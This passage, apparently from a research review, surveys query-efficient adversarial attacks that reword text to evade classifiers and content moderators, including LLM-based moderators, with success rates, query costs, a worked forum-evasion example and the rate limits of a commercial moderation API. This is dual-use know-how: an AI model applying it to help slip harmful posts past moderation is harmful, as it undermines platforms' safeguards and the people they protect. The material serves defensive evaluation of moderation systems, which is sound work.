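In LimeAttack, the attacker submits as many versions of the text as it has words, each with several randomly chosen words masked, and records the verdicts. The attacker then trains a simple linear model to predict the verdict from which words were present, counting versions close to the original more heavily, and ranks the words by their weights in this model. This ranking takes about as many queries as GreedySelect, but it is rougher because each verdict is a yes or no instead of a number.

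A rough ranking is still worth having. On short film reviews with BERT and a budget of 1,000 queries, Zhu and colleagues raised the success rate from 30.1% with random word order to 39.3% with their ranking. The average number of queries hardly changed, at 157 and 153.

### What hiding scores costs the attacker

Zhu and colleagues also compared LimeAttack with score-based attacks on the same texts, this time without a query budget. The figures below are for TextFooler, which uses scores, and LimeAttack, which uses only verdicts.

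| Texts and classifier | TextFooler: queries (success) | LimeAttack: queries (success) |
|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews, BERT | 51 (46.5%) | 821 (47.6%) |
| Short film reviews, convolutional network | 52 (60.9%) | 269 (62.5%) |
| Film-review sentences, convolutional network | 52 (51.0%) | 150 (51.0%) |
| News items, convolutional network | 44 (32.1%) | 879 (38.1%) |

The attack without scores needed 3 to 20 times as many queries for a similar or better success rate. The factor of 20 may be unreliable, since TextFooler's figure of 44 queries for news looks surprisingly low. Ranking the 43 words of an average item should take nearly all of them.

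Besides hidden scores, the two attacks differ in how many candidate texts they keep after each round of replacements. LimeAttack keeps ten and TextFooler keeps one, and testing more candidates takes more queries whatever the service returns. When Zhu and colleagues limited LimeAttack to 100 queries per text, it still succeeded on 29.2% of the short film reviews with BERT. TextFooler succeeded on 46.5%, using an average of 51 queries. Hiding scores should therefore make a search take several times as many queries, but a service cannot count on it to stop most searches if attackers can send that many.

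This protection would also limit customers, since a site that receives only verdicts can't set its own threshold or send borderline posts to a moderator. A provider could compromise by giving scores only to vetted customers and verdicts to everyone else.

Rounding the scores is a weaker compromise. Rounded to one decimal place, the gardener comment scores 0.9. The score falls to 0.7 without "gardener" and to 0.8 without "did", but removing any other single word leaves it at 0.9, so the member can still see which two words matter. Rounding would hide more in a long review, where a single word usually moves the score less. But an attacker who starts by removing half the review would cause much larger drops, many of which would still be visible after rounding.

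Whether hiding scores helps a platform also depends on where else its classifier is available. A forum that shows commenters only a verdict gains little if it rents a model whose API returns scores to anyone with an account. An attacker can rank the words through the API and use the forum only to check the final text.

The ranking does not have to come from the real classifier either. In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) list several hard-label attacks that estimate importance in other ways, including one that keeps a running table of which edits flipped the verdict. Another, VIWHard, learns to recognise important words from a surrogate classifier and then ranks the words of a new text without querying the target. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) likewise calculates word importance on a small proxy model. Hiding scores cannot prevent this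 kind of ranking, but the attacker still needs to query the real classifier to find out whether the replacements work.

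## Searching with only a yes-or-no verdict

Small changes to a flagged text hardly ever change the verdict. In most decision-based attacks on text, the attacker therefore starts by changing enough words to get past the classifier, however badly the result reads, and then works back towards the original.

### Three stages

*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) set out the pattern that later methods follow. The attacker replaces randomly chosen words with synonyms until the verdict flips, then restores as many of the original words as possible without getting the text flagged again. Finally, the attacker looks for closer substitutes for the original words that are still missing.

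Suppose the crime forum shows only verdicts, and the member starts again from "Finished it yesterday and the gardener did it". The results below are invented.

| Stage | Comment at the end of the stage | Words changed | Queries so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | Completed it lately and the groundsman performed it | 4 of 8 | 4 |
| Restoring originals | Finished it yesterday and the groundsman performed it | 2 of 8 | 9 |
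| Closer substitutes | Finished it yesterday and the groundsman arranged it | 2 of 8 | 14 |

In the first stage, the member replaces "Finished", "yesterday", "did" and "gardener" in turn, submitting the comment after each change, and only the fourth version stays up. The member then tries restoring each of the first three original words separately. The member doesn't need to test "gardener", because restoring it would recreate the third version, which the forum flagged. Each of the three words can return on its own, but when the member combines them, "did" brings the flag back. These tests take five queries. The last five queries test substitutes for "performed". The member had an evasive text after four queries, and the other ten only made it read better.

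Longer texts require more queries at every stage. Maheshwary and colleagues let the attacker change up to 30% of the words at the start, which takes at most 13 queries for a 43-word text and 64 for a 215-word one. Restoring the original words takes up to two queries per changed word, one to test the original alone and one to test it together with the other originals. The third stage has no natural end, because each word can have 50 synonyms and a slightly better combination nearly always exists.

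The middle stage, which restores original words, removes most of the changes. On film reviews with BERT, 20% of the words differed from the original after the random start, 6% after the middle stage, and 3% after the search for closer substitutes. Without the middle stage, the final search took at least five times as long and still left 4% of the words changed.

### How later methods save queries

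Maheshwary and colleagues used a genetic algorithm for the third stage. The attacker keeps up to 30 evasive texts, makes new ones by taking each word at random from one of two existing texts, and then tries to improve one word in each. To do this, the attacker tests the original word and, if that fails, every synonym. In the worst case, a round takes more than 1,000 queries, and the search can run for 100 rounds.

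Ye (2022) argued in *TextHoaxer* that real services limit queries, and that keeping many candidate texts produces poor results when few queries are allowed. TextHoaxer keeps only one candidate. It represents each word as a list of numbers and adjusts those numbers to keep the meaning close to the original while changing few words. LeapAttack, from the same year, alternates between such numbers and real words, using random samples to estimate which direction to move in. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *HQA-Attack* that both methods still waste queries because their estimates of the direction are often wrong.

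An attacker can also reduce the number of queries by learning from earlier verdicts. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) observed in *TextHacker* that changing a word in an evasive text often flips the verdict, which shows which words are keeping the text from being flagged. The attacker records this in a table of weights. If the text still passes after a swap, the new word gains weight and its position in the sentence loses some. If the text is flagged again, the weights move the other way. The attacker then concentrates on restoring the original words in positions that seem not to matter.

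With this table, TextHacker needs only four candidates. On film reviews with BERT and a budget of 2,000 queries, it succeeded on 81.5% of texts and changed 3.4% of the words. Without the table, it succeeded on 79.6% of texts but changed 6.2% of the words. By contrast, the success rate of genetic search fell from 77% to 65% when Yu and colleagues cut its group from 30 candidates to four.

HQA-Attack, proposed by Liu and colleagues, saves queries by comparing rewordings with the original on the attacker's own machine. For each changed word, the attacker submits versions with five random synonyms and, of those that pass, keeps the one closest in meaning to the original. The attacker then compares five more synonyms by meaning alone, without submitting them, which suggests what kind of word would be closer still. In the best case this takes about six queries per word instead of about 50, but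 in the worst case the attacker still has to go through the whole list of synonyms.

HQA-Attack uses some of the saved queries for a more careful restoring stage. After restoring each word, it recalculates which original word would help most. For *m* changed words, this takes between *m* and *m*(*m*+1)/2 queries. Eight changed words need 8 to 36 queries, but 67, a typical number after its random start on a 215-word review, could need up to 2,278.

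Liu and colleagues also tested the method on Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud language services, using 100 short film reviews and at most 350 queries per review. Its texts were closer in meaning to the originals than TextHoaxer's, with a similarity of 82% against 76% on Google's service and 83% against 78% on Alibaba's. The share of words changed was nearly the same, at about 7% and 6%. Yu and colleagues ran a smaller test on Amazon's sentiment service, where TextHacker succeeded on 75% of 20 reviews and two earlier methods on 65%, a difference of two reviews. An attack took 5.7 minutes on average.

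The most recent of these methods saves queries by rejecting candidates before submitting them. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, criticise earlier searches for settling one word and moving on, which can rule out good combinations. In LBA, short for "low-query budget hard-label attack", the attacker picks any of the changed words at random, swaps in a random synonym, and calculates

acceptance rate = min(1, π(new) / π(current) × *c*)

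Here π estimates how promising a text is, and *c* is a correction based on how similar the two texts are to the original. π is the product of how often changes at that position have produced evasive texts so far and a score for the quality of the text. The quality score is based on the share of words restored, similarity of meaning, grammar and fluency, all of which the attacker can measure privately.

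The attacker submits the new text only if its acceptance rate exceeds a random number, so it occasionally submits a weak candidate, which keeps the search from getting stuck. On short reviews, 29% of the texts that reached the classifier evaded it, so each verdict provided about 0.87 bits of information, compared with 0.08 bits when one change in a hundred flips the verdict.

### Success with small budgets

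Guo and colleagues tested LBA on 500 texts from each of four collections. To set realistic budgets, they measured the average number of queries made by TextFooler, which uses the classifier's scores. They then tested each attack at three budgets around that average, counting every query from the random start onwards. The table gives the success rates against a BERT classifier at the smallest budgets.

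| Texts (average words) | TextFooler's average queries | Smallest budget | Success without scores | TextFooler's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (20) | 110 | 50 | 91% | 14% |
| News items (43) | 255 | 100 | 78% | 16% |
| Reviews of businesses (152) | 406 | 200 | 97% | 32% |
| Film reviews (215) | 733 | 400 | 87% | 40% |

The averages depend on the set-up. Zhu and colleagues measured 51 queries for TextFooler on short film reviews, less than half the figure here.

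TextFooler does badly under a tight budget because it ranks the words first and produces no evasive text until its last replacement works. Attacks that don't use scores usually have an evasive text after a few random drafts and can then stop at any time. Even at the largest budgets (150 to 1,000 queries), LBA succeeded more often than TextFooler on all four collections and changed fewer words. On film reviews, for example, LBA succeeded on 93% of texts and changed 3.7% of the words, compared with 75% and 5.4% for TextFooler.

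This weakens the case for hiding scores. The estimate that hiding them multiplies the number of queries by 3 to 20 came from LimeAttack, which starts from the original text, where verdicts are least informative. But the comparison with TextFooler does not show that scores are worthless, because TextFooler dates from 2020 and an attacker with scores could do better.

Guo and colleagues also attacked three large language models. With 200 queries per business review, the attacks succeeded on 75% of texts against Vicuna, 63% against Llama 2 and 51% against GPT-4o, so all three were harder to fool than BERT. With 50 queries per short review, the rates were 97%, 90% and 72%, and only GPT-4o was clearly harder to fool than BERT. LBA also had to change more of each business review, 22% of the words for GPT-4o compared with 8% for BERT. Guo and colleagues list a "mini" version of GPT-4o from March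 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

### What more queries buy

The table of success rates has one column for all the attacks without scores because they share a first stage, a random search for an evasive text, which determines whether they succeed. The later stages only improve the text it finds. More queries allow more random drafts, but tripling the budget for short reviews raised the success rate only from 91% to 95%.

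The methods differ in how much of the original text they can recover. The next table shows the share of words still changed when the query budget ran out. Within each column, every method had the same success rate.

| Method | Short reviews, 50 queries | Short reviews, 150 queries | Film reviews, 400 queries | Film reviews, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | 31% | 24% | 23% | 19% |
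| TextHoaxer | 22% | 16% | 14% | 9% |
| LeapAttack | 24% | 15% | 20% | 9% |
| HQA-Attack | 25% | 14% | 18% | 10% |
| LBA | 14% | 12% | 4% | 4% |

In a 20-word review, genetic search with 50 queries leaves about six words changed, while LBA leaves about three. By this measure, LBA with 50 queries matches HQA-Attack with 150. On long reviews, LBA gets better results with 400 queries than any other method does with 1,000. LBA gains much less from a larger budget, which suggests that it has already found most of the improvement that synonyms allow.

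Each of these comparisons comes from researchers testing their own method, and the older methods rank differently from one test to another. HQA-Attack beat TextHoaxer at every budget from 100 to 1,000 queries in tests by Liu and colleagues, but TextHoaxer changed fewer words than HQA-Attack at the smallest budget on all four collections in tests by Guo and colleagues. LBA's lead is large enough that a different set-up might shrink it without removing it.

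An attack's success rate depends mostly on how much rewording the researchers accept, because heavy rewording makes success easy. Zhu and colleagues counted a search as successful only if it changed less than 10% of the words, which allows one changed word in a 20-word review. Under that rule, LeapAttack with 100 queries succeeded on 26.5% of short reviews against BERT. Guo and colleagues ran the same attack on the same collection with the same number of queries but without the rule, and it succeeded on 94%, changing 17% of the words. Across four collections, the methods that Zhu and colleagues tested against BERT with 100 queries had success rates from 9.8% to 37.4%.

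The list of substitutes also matters. Yu and colleagues allowed only four substitutes per word and changes to fewer than 25% of the words. Under these limits, TextHacker succeeded on 73% of short reviews, even with 2,000 queries.

A platform can also make the random start fail more often by training its classifier on evasive texts. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues on news items, BERT classified 3% of the texts correctly after an attack with 1,000 queries. Three kinds of defensive training raised this to between 13% and 22%, but most searches still succeeded.

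### Whether the meaning survives

To check whether the rewordings kept the original meaning, Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4o to classify the texts that had fooled BERT at the smallest budgets. If GPT-4o still gave a text its original label, the rewording had probably kept the meaning. Multiplying the share of these texts that kept their label by the success rate gives the proportion of all texts for which the search both fooled BERT and kept the label.

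| Texts | Success rate | Successes that kept the label: genetic search / LBA | Share of all texts: genetic search / LBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 91% | 61% / 66% | 55% / 60% |
| News items | 78% | 79% / 87% | 62% / 68% |
| Reviews of businesses | 97% | 93% / 95% | 90% / 92% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 61% / 92% | 53% / 80% |

For short reviews, GPT-4o judged that a third of LBA's successes no longer had their original label. Some of these judgments are mistakes, since GPT-4o also misjudged 8.5% of the unaltered reviews, but in a large share of cases the rewording probably did change the sentiment. Changing three words can be enough in a short text because it has so few. At 50 queries per search, LBA used about 83 queries for each short review that fooled BERT and kept its label.

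Human volunteers gave similar answers. Ten of them labelled 50 texts that each attack had produced with the medium budgets. They chose the original label for 70% of LBA's short reviews and 91% of its long ones, compared with 63% and 64% for genetic search. Liu and colleagues, whose main tests allowed 1,000 queries, ran a check of the same size and got 87% for HQA-Attack on short reviews, while Guo and colleagues got 65%. The larger budget may explain part of that gap, but so could the different volunteers and the small sample of 50 texts.

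These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often people give the original texts the expected label. Zhu and colleagues' judges gave it to 81% of unaltered short reviews and 77% of evasive versions with at most 10% of the words changed, so the rewording lowered that rate by only about four or five points.

Keeping the label is also a low standard. In one restaurant review, LBA changed the description of the service from "top notch" to "top buttocks". Any reader can tell that the customer was happy, but also that something is wrong with the sentence. When Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it fully understood LBA's texts, it answered yes for 68% of the long film reviews but only 38% of the short ones and 16% of the news items. An evader who wants readers to take a post seriously would have to reject many texts that count as successes in the experiments.

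Moderation could be easier or harder to attack than the tasks in these tests, which include classifying sentiment and news topics. The sentiment of a review usually depends on many words, most of which have harmless synonyms. A rule violation may depend on one or two words whose closest synonyms break the same rule, so random replacement would fail more often. A milder synonym might pass only because the new text no longer breaks the rule, and an automatic test would wrongly count that as an evasion. Any wrong topic counts as a success when attacking a news classifier, but someone evading moderation needs one particular verdict.

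### Staying close to the original

*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) argues that starting from a heavily altered text may be wasteful if only light rewordings are useful. Like Zhu and colleagues' method, it works outwards from the original. The attacker looks for a small set of words that keeps the verdict the same when other words are missing, and replaces those words first. For example, if the forum still flags the gardener comment nearly every time "gardener" and "did" remain and random other words are missing, those two words form such a set. Testing words together can reveal combinations that a ranking of single words misses.

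Finding the set takes many queries, so PivotAttack limits this step to a fixed share of the budget. It divides those queries using a multi-armed bandit method, which gives more trials to the options that are hardest to tell apart. To save queries, the attacker also moves on to another text if masking random words hardly ever changes the verdict, since replacing a few words with synonyms is then unlikely to change it. With 100 queries per text, Liang and colleagues report a better balance of high success and few changed words than seven earlier methods, including LimeAttack.

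When attacks must stay within limits on rewording, different methods succeed on different texts. OASIS, by Chen and colleagues, therefore runs three attacks in sequence under one shared query budget. If the first finds no successful rewording within the limits, the next starts again from the original text with the remaining queries. Seven available attacks give 210 possible sequences. The best sequence need not consist of the three strongest attacks, because these tend to succeed on the same texts, while a weaker attack may succeed on some where they fail. Chen and colleagues chose their sequence using 100 short film reviews and a private copy of BERT, then reused it against other classifiers, so choosing it took no queries to the targets.

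## Measured costs on moderation tasks

Most published query counts come from attacks on film-review and news-topic classifiers. The closest well-measured task to moderation is misinformation detection, where a platform wants to find propaganda or false claims whose writers want them to evade detection.

### Four tasks without a query limit

*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) introduced BODEGA, a benchmark for testing attacks and classifiers on the same texts. In each of its four tasks, the classifier labels about 400 test texts as credible or not. Propaganda recognition uses single sentences from news articles, averaging 24 words. Fact-checking texts average 41 words and combine a claim with evidence for or against it. Rumour detection uses Twitter threads of about 320 words. The fourth task uses whole news articles of about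 709 words, half of them from strongly partisan sources.

BODEGA gives each attempt a score between 0 and 1:

BODEGA score = verdict changed (1 or 0) × similarity of meaning × similarity of characters

The number of queries doesn't affect the score. Przybyła and colleagues recorded it but set no limit, because some services allow far more submissions than others.

Researchers tested eight attacks on four classifiers: a small neural network called BiLSTM, BERT, and two sizes of Google's language model Gemma. BERT-ATTACK was the best attack on three of the four tasks. It ranks words by their effect on the classifier's score and replaces the most important ones with words that a language model suggests. It took an average of 76 queries for a propaganda sentence, 153 for a fact-checking text, 860 for a Twitter thread and 910 for a news article. An article is 29 times as long as a propaganda sentence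 but took only 12 times as many queries. A genetic search took 887 queries per propaganda sentence.

These averages count any change of verdict, including a credible text relabelled as non-credible, which doesn't help anyone evade moderation. BODEGA therefore includes a second test, limited to non-credible texts that the classifier had recognised correctly. Against BERT, the best-scoring attacks took 100 queries for propaganda, 207 for fact-checking, 174 for rumours and 754 for news articles. The two tests differ most on rumours. The best attack took 4,425 queries and scored only 0.20 when any change of verdict counted, while the best attack at hiding rumours took 174 and scored 0.39. Different attacks may have scored best in the two tests, but hiding a rumour seems to be much easier than making an ordinary thread look like one.

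Larger models were not consistently harder to attack. On news articles, the best attack took 648 queries against BERT and 1,561 against the larger Gemma model, but on fact-checking texts it took 147 against BERT and 142 against Gemma.

The propaganda and news tasks are the most realistic because the text's author controls all of it. In the other two tasks, the attacker could also change the evidence or other people's replies, which someone posting on a platform usually can't do.

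### Thousands of queries per text

*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6 on Robustness of Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes InCrediblAE, a competition that used BODEGA. Six teams attacked three classifiers: BiLSTM, BERT and a model that the organisers had trained on evasive texts to make it harder to fool. The organisers added a fifth task, on tweets about COVID-19, to the original four. They ranked the teams by BODEGA score, which did not penalise extra queries.

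The second-place team, TextTrojaners, used an average of 4,097 queries per propaganda sentence and 10,619 per Twitter thread against BERT, and 15,458 per thread against the hardened classifier. The winning team, OpenFact, didn't report its query counts.

Many of these queries raised scores very little. On propaganda sentences, TextTrojaners scored 0.70 against the BiLSTM classifier with 593 queries per text, while the third-placed team, TurQUaz, scored 0.68 with 96.

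Training a classifier on evasive texts doesn't reliably increase the number of queries an attack needs. On propaganda, TextTrojaners needed 2.5 times as many queries against the classifier trained this way as against BERT, but still changed the verdict on 97% of the texts. On fact-checking, the number of queries fell from 1,391 to 499.

A high BODEGA score also didn't guarantee that an evasive text was usable. Human judges took 100 fact-checking texts from each team that had evaded the hardened classifier and compared them with the originals. The last column below divides each team's queries per text by its success rate and by the share of successes that kept their meaning.

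| Team | Queries per text | Success rate | Successes that kept their meaning | Queries per usable text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINAI | 43 | 50% | 99% | 87 |
| TurQUaz | 91 | 100% | 62% | 146 |
| MMU_NLP | 201 | 68% | 96% | 308 |
| Palöri | 118 | 100% | 14% | 841 |
| TextTrojaners | 499 | 100% | 7% | about 7,100 |

TextTrojaners succeeded on every text but needed about 80 times as many queries per usable text as SINAI, which came last in the official ranking. This ratio is rough because it is based on only seven texts. Fact-checking is an unusually strict test of whether an attack preserves meaning, since replacing one name or date changes the claim. SINAI altered characters instead of words, which left the claims readable, although the organisers point out that readers may distrust text that looks manipulated.

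The organisers concluded that the first defence should be limiting access to the classifier, because the newer attacks outperformed earlier ones but also used more queries.

### A cap of 50 queries

Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, measured the effect of a limit of 50 queries per text, using BODEGA's four tasks and four classifiers. They based the limit on estimates that social networks let a user submit between 10 and 100 posts a day.

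The TREPAT attack method saves queries by having a language model on the attacker's computer suggest rewrites, so only testing them takes queries. In the simple version, the attacker submits the rewrites as they are. In the full version, the attacker splits them into small changes, tests these separately and combines the ones that lower the score most. This takes more queries but keeps the text closer to the original.

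The table shows how often TREPAT, BERT-ATTACK, and a modified BERT-ATTACK changed BERT's verdict. The modified version takes the words in random order, so it can start replacing them from the first query. The second column, from InCrediblAE, gives BERT-ATTACK's results without a query limit.

| Texts (average words) | Ranked words, no limit: success (queries) | Ranked words, 50 queries | Random order, 50 queries | Whole rewrites, 50 queries | Small changes, 50 queries |
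|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda sentences (24) | 70% (80) | 35% | 35% | 56% | 39% |
| Fact-checking texts (41) | 77% (147) | 31% | 17% | 64% | 44% |
| Twitter threads (320) | 44% (774) | 5% | 6% | 17% | 14% |
| News articles (709) | 96% (648) | 0% | 11% | 30% | 19% |

A limit of 50 queries halved BERT-ATTACK's success on propaganda sentences and eliminated it on news articles. Ranking the words of a 24-word sentence takes about 24 queries, which leaves about 26 for replacements. With all four classifiers, the attack reached the limit on every article while it was still ranking words.

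Random order is the better choice for long articles, but ranking works better on fact-checking texts. Ranking leaves only about nine queries for replacements on these texts, yet it succeeded nearly twice as often as random order. The verdict there probably depends on a few specific words, such as a name or a number, and random order rarely reaches them before the queries run out. The two methods did equally well on propaganda sentences.

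Rewriting with a language model raised the success rate on articles to 30%. Part of the advantage may come from changing several words with each query, whereas BERT-ATTACK replaces them one at a time. But the advantage depends on the classifier. Against the smaller Gemma model, random word replacement succeeded on 28% of articles and whole rewrites on 22.5%.

Whole rewrites of short texts look better in the table than they are. Rewritten propaganda sentences had a meaning similarity of only 0.54 and a character similarity of 0.46 to the originals, so many of the successful rewrites were probably different sentences. Rewritten articles scored 0.90 and 0.98 because most of the text was unchanged.

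The limit also greatly reduced the success of BeamAttack, TextTrojaners' method. Without a limit, it changed BERT's verdict on 80% to 100% of the texts in each of the four tasks. With 50 queries, it succeeded on 24% of propaganda sentences, 10% of fact-checking texts, 4% of threads and no articles. Przybyła and colleagues had lowered its settings to save queries, but acknowledge that better tuning might have helped.

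All these rates count changes of verdict in either direction. About 71% of the sentences in BODEGA's propaganda task are credible, and for those, success means getting the sentence flagged. The rates therefore show how much a limit hinders each search, but not how often propaganda would get through.

### Whom the cap stops

Dividing total queries by successes measures how the limit affects an attacker with many texts. Without a limit, BERT-ATTACK used about 115 queries for each propaganda sentence whose verdict it changed. With the limit, it used 117, because it succeeded half as often but also used half as many queries on each sentence. On fact-checking texts, the limit reduced queries per success from 191 to 151 by forcing the attack to give up on hard texts early.

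A limit on queries per text therefore hinders someone who needs one particular text to get through more than someone who has many texts and doesn't mind which ones do. A limit on an account's total queries affects both.

This result is different for longer texts. With a limit of 50 queries per article, BERT-ATTACK would not have succeeded on any article. Rewriting the whole text still worked, but it took about 127 queries per successful article, compared with 39 per successful fact-checking text.

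### From 10 to 250 queries

Przybyła and colleagues repeated the comparison with limits of 10, 50, 100 and 250 queries, averaging the BODEGA scores over all tasks and classifiers. Both versions of TREPAT clearly beat the other methods at limits from 10 to 100. Methods designed for unlimited queries, such as BeamAttack, showed their advantage only at 250.

A platform that tests its classifier without a query limit may therefore prepare for the wrong attack, because the attack that works best with thousands of queries can be nearly useless with 50, and one that seemed mediocre may then be the most dangerous. The number of queries needed also depends on text length, which is not visible in the average. A limit of 250 queries is ample for ranking the words of a propaganda sentence or a fact-checking text, but too small for an average Twitter thread or news article.

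Two linguists compared TREPAT's evasive texts with those of the strongest competing method for each task and classifier. They saw 350 pairs, with both texts in a pair made from the same original, and chose which text kept the meaning better and which sounded more natural.

| Texts | Preferred TREPAT for meaning | Preferred TREPAT for naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda sentences | 64% | 53% |
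| Fact-checking texts | 66% | 40% |
| Twitter threads | 69% | 52% |
| News articles | 75% | 59% |

The linguists agreed on meaning in 75% of the cases where both made a clear choice, and on naturalness in 63%. The naturalness figure is not far above the 50% expected by chance, so small differences in naturalness mean little. The linguists also judged only which of two texts was better, so a text that changed the meaning could still win if the other was worse. TREPAT sometimes repeated information or misplaced a phrase, which may explain its poor result for naturalness on fact-checking texts.

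### The scores that a poster doesn't see

The most important limitation is that the attacker in these experiments saw the classifier's score after every query, whereas someone posting on a platform would usually see only whether the text was accepted. Przybyła and colleagues deliberately kept the scores visible so that platforms could use TREPAT to test their own classifiers but attackers couldn't apply it directly to a live platform.

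If the service returned only verdicts, without scores, these methods would succeed less often within 50 queries or need more queries to reach the same success rates. BERT-ATTACK could no longer rank the words, and the full version of TREPAT couldn't identify which small changes were worth combining. Trying words in random order would also work less well, because the attacker wouldn't know which of several substitutes had brought the text closer to passing.

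It is harder to say how much hiding scores hinders attackers, since its effect in tests on film reviews and news items varied widely from one attack to another. The TREPAT experiments didn't include an attack designed to work from verdicts alone, so they don't show how well such an attack could work on misinformation.

SCPN, an older attack in BODEGA, paraphrases the whole text and ignores the classifier's scores. It needed about 12 queries and changed the verdict on 54% of propaganda sentences, but semantic similarity was only 0.38. On news articles it succeeded 82% of the time, but character similarity was 0.02, so almost nothing of the original article was left. This suggests that an attacker can change a verdict with few queries and without seeing scores if they don't care what the text says afterwards.

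### Tests on hosted services

BODEGA, InCrediblAE and TREPAT share four tasks and two classifiers, BiLSTM and BERT, so their query counts are directly comparable if they count the same kind of verdict change as a success. Tests on hosted services are closer to real moderation, but they measure cost differently.

In an early test, *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) attacked Perspective and several other services with Wikipedia comments averaging 55 words. The attack ranked sentences and then words by their effect on the score, tried five small alterations to each important word and kept the best. It succeeded on 60% of comments against Perspective, compared with 34% for an earlier method.

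Li and colleagues reported time instead of queries, with an average of 103 seconds per comment on Perspective and 23 on a service called ParallelDots. These times depend on network delays and on how fast each service answers, so they don't show which attack needed more queries. The steps of the method allow a rough estimate of the number of queries. Ranking all the words takes about 55 queries, and testing five alterations for each of about three changed words takes 15. With a few more for the sentences, a typical success would take at most about 75. This estimate is close to BERT-ATTACK's average for BODEGA's propaganda sentences and about half its average for fact-checking texts.

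When Li and colleagues ran the altered comments through a commercial spelling checker, the attack's success rate on Perspective fell from 60% to 36%. They reported their findings to the companies, which promised fixes, so the results apply to the services as they were at that time.

Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, tested Perspective on about 20,700 hateful tweets. They found the most toxic words by removing each word in turn, then applied one of seven fixed alterations to characters or spacing. The share of tweets no longer rated toxic ranged from 31% to 87%.

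The researchers did not report how many queries each tweet took, but their procedure implies one for the original, one for each word and one for the altered version. A 20-word tweet would therefore take 22 queries, 20 of them to choose which words to alter. An alteration that applies to the whole tweet doesn't need that step. Perspective first allowed the researchers 10 queries per second and raised this to 50 when they asked, so the rate limit hardly constrained them.

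The 87% includes tweets for which Perspective returned no score because it didn't recognise the language. Without them, the rate for the same alteration is 80%. For another alteration, leaving them out reduces the rate from 84% to 50%. An unscored post counts as an evasion if the platform publishes it, but not if the platform holds it for review. Kahu and Ahuja also counted a tweet as a success if its score fell from above 0.66 to anything lower, so a forum with a threshold of 0.50 would still have removed some of those tweets.

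The paper appeared in 2025, but its references and access dates are from 2019, so it is weak evidence about how Perspective behaved in 2025. In it, Kahu and Ahuja found that Perspective had begun giving high toxicity scores to the altered texts from a 2017 attack, which shows how quickly such results can become outdated.

### Language models as moderators

Many platforms now use large language models as moderators, and two studies from 2026 suggest that these models can also be evaded with few attempts. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, 2026) tested thirteen moderation systems, including commercial APIs, on altered versions of harmful texts. At three queries per text, the systems detected fewer than 1% of the altered texts, while people recognised the harmful content in more than 86%.

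Three queries is far fewer than the dozens or hundreds in the BODEGA experiments, but that count excludes preparation. Yang and colleagues changed how the text looked instead of searching for new words, and they first ran two rounds of studies with human participants to learn which changes left the text readable. These studies need to be done only once, so the effort per text falls as the attacker reuses the results. BODEGA's attacks start a new search for every text.

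In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested moderators including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on Chinese texts about subjects such as gambling, fraud and abuse. They sorted 5,002 texts into 229 groups of similar content. For each group, a language model developed a rewriting strategy over twelve rounds, revising it after each round based on which rewrites had passed moderation. A rewrite that passed counted as a success only if the same language model, in a separate check, judged its harmful intent still recognisable.

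The average success rate across seven leading models was 80.3%. It was about 73% for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 89% for the most vulnerable model, GLM 5.1. Abusive texts had the lowest average success rate, at 62.5%, compared with 92% for pornographic texts.

Each of the twelve rounds tests a strategy on several texts from a group, and the attacker can then reuse the finished strategy on other texts. The queries used to develop it are spread over all of these texts, so twelve rounds does not mean twelve queries per text. The attack also had an advantage because it started from real posts that had already escaped moderation on Chinese platforms before users reported them, whereas BODEGA's stricter test starts only from texts that the classifier has caught.

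## Rate limits and posting caps: how queries become hours and days

The TextFooler attack took an average of 733 queries to reword a long film review. Sending that many can take from just over a minute to more than two weeks, depending on how fast the hosted service or platform lets one customer or account submit text.

### How a rate limiter works

One common design gives each customer a store of credits. Every request costs one credit, and the service refuses requests from anyone who has none left. The store starts with *b* credits, called the burst allowance, and refills at a steady rate of *r* credits per second, but never above *b*. Sending *Q* queries as fast as the service allows therefore takes about

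time = (Q − b) / r

and there is no wait at all if *Q* is no larger than *b*.

Suppose a service allows the crime forum member one query per second with a burst allowance of ten. The eight queries that rank the words of "Finished it yesterday and the gardener did it" go through at once. The burst allowance hardly matters in a long search, where 733 queries take 723 seconds, or about 12 minutes, instead of 733 seconds.

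Services often apply several caps at the same time. OpenAI sets limits on requests per minute, requests per day and tokens per minute, among others, and a customer has to stop at whichever limit comes first. Three English words make about four tokens. If each text has *L* tokens, then

queries per minute = the smaller of (requests per minute) and (tokens per minute / L)

In May 2026 the free tier of OpenAI's moderation service allowed 250 requests and 10,000 tokens per minute. An attacker could send 250 texts a minute if they averaged no more than 40 tokens, or about 30 words. With longer texts, the attacker reached the token cap first and could send only about 175 43-word comments or 11 709-word news articles a minute.

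The free tier also had a cap of 5,000 requests per day, which someone sending 250 a minute would use up in 20 minutes. The daily cap therefore restricts a very large search more than the other two limits do, unless the texts are longer than 2,880 tokens, in which case the token cap allows fewer than 5,000 of them a day.

### OpenAI's limits by tier

The limits below are for OpenAI's *omni-moderation* as of 13 May 2026. The last column shows how long 733 queries would take with a 215-word text (about 290 tokens). At that length, the token cap determines the time in every tier.

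| Tier | Requests per minute | Requests per day | Tokens per minute | Time for 733 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 250 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 21 minutes |
| Tier 1 | 500 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 21 minutes |
| Tier 2 | 500 | no cap | 20,000 | 11 minutes |
| Tier 3 | 1,000 | no cap | 50,000 | 4 minutes |
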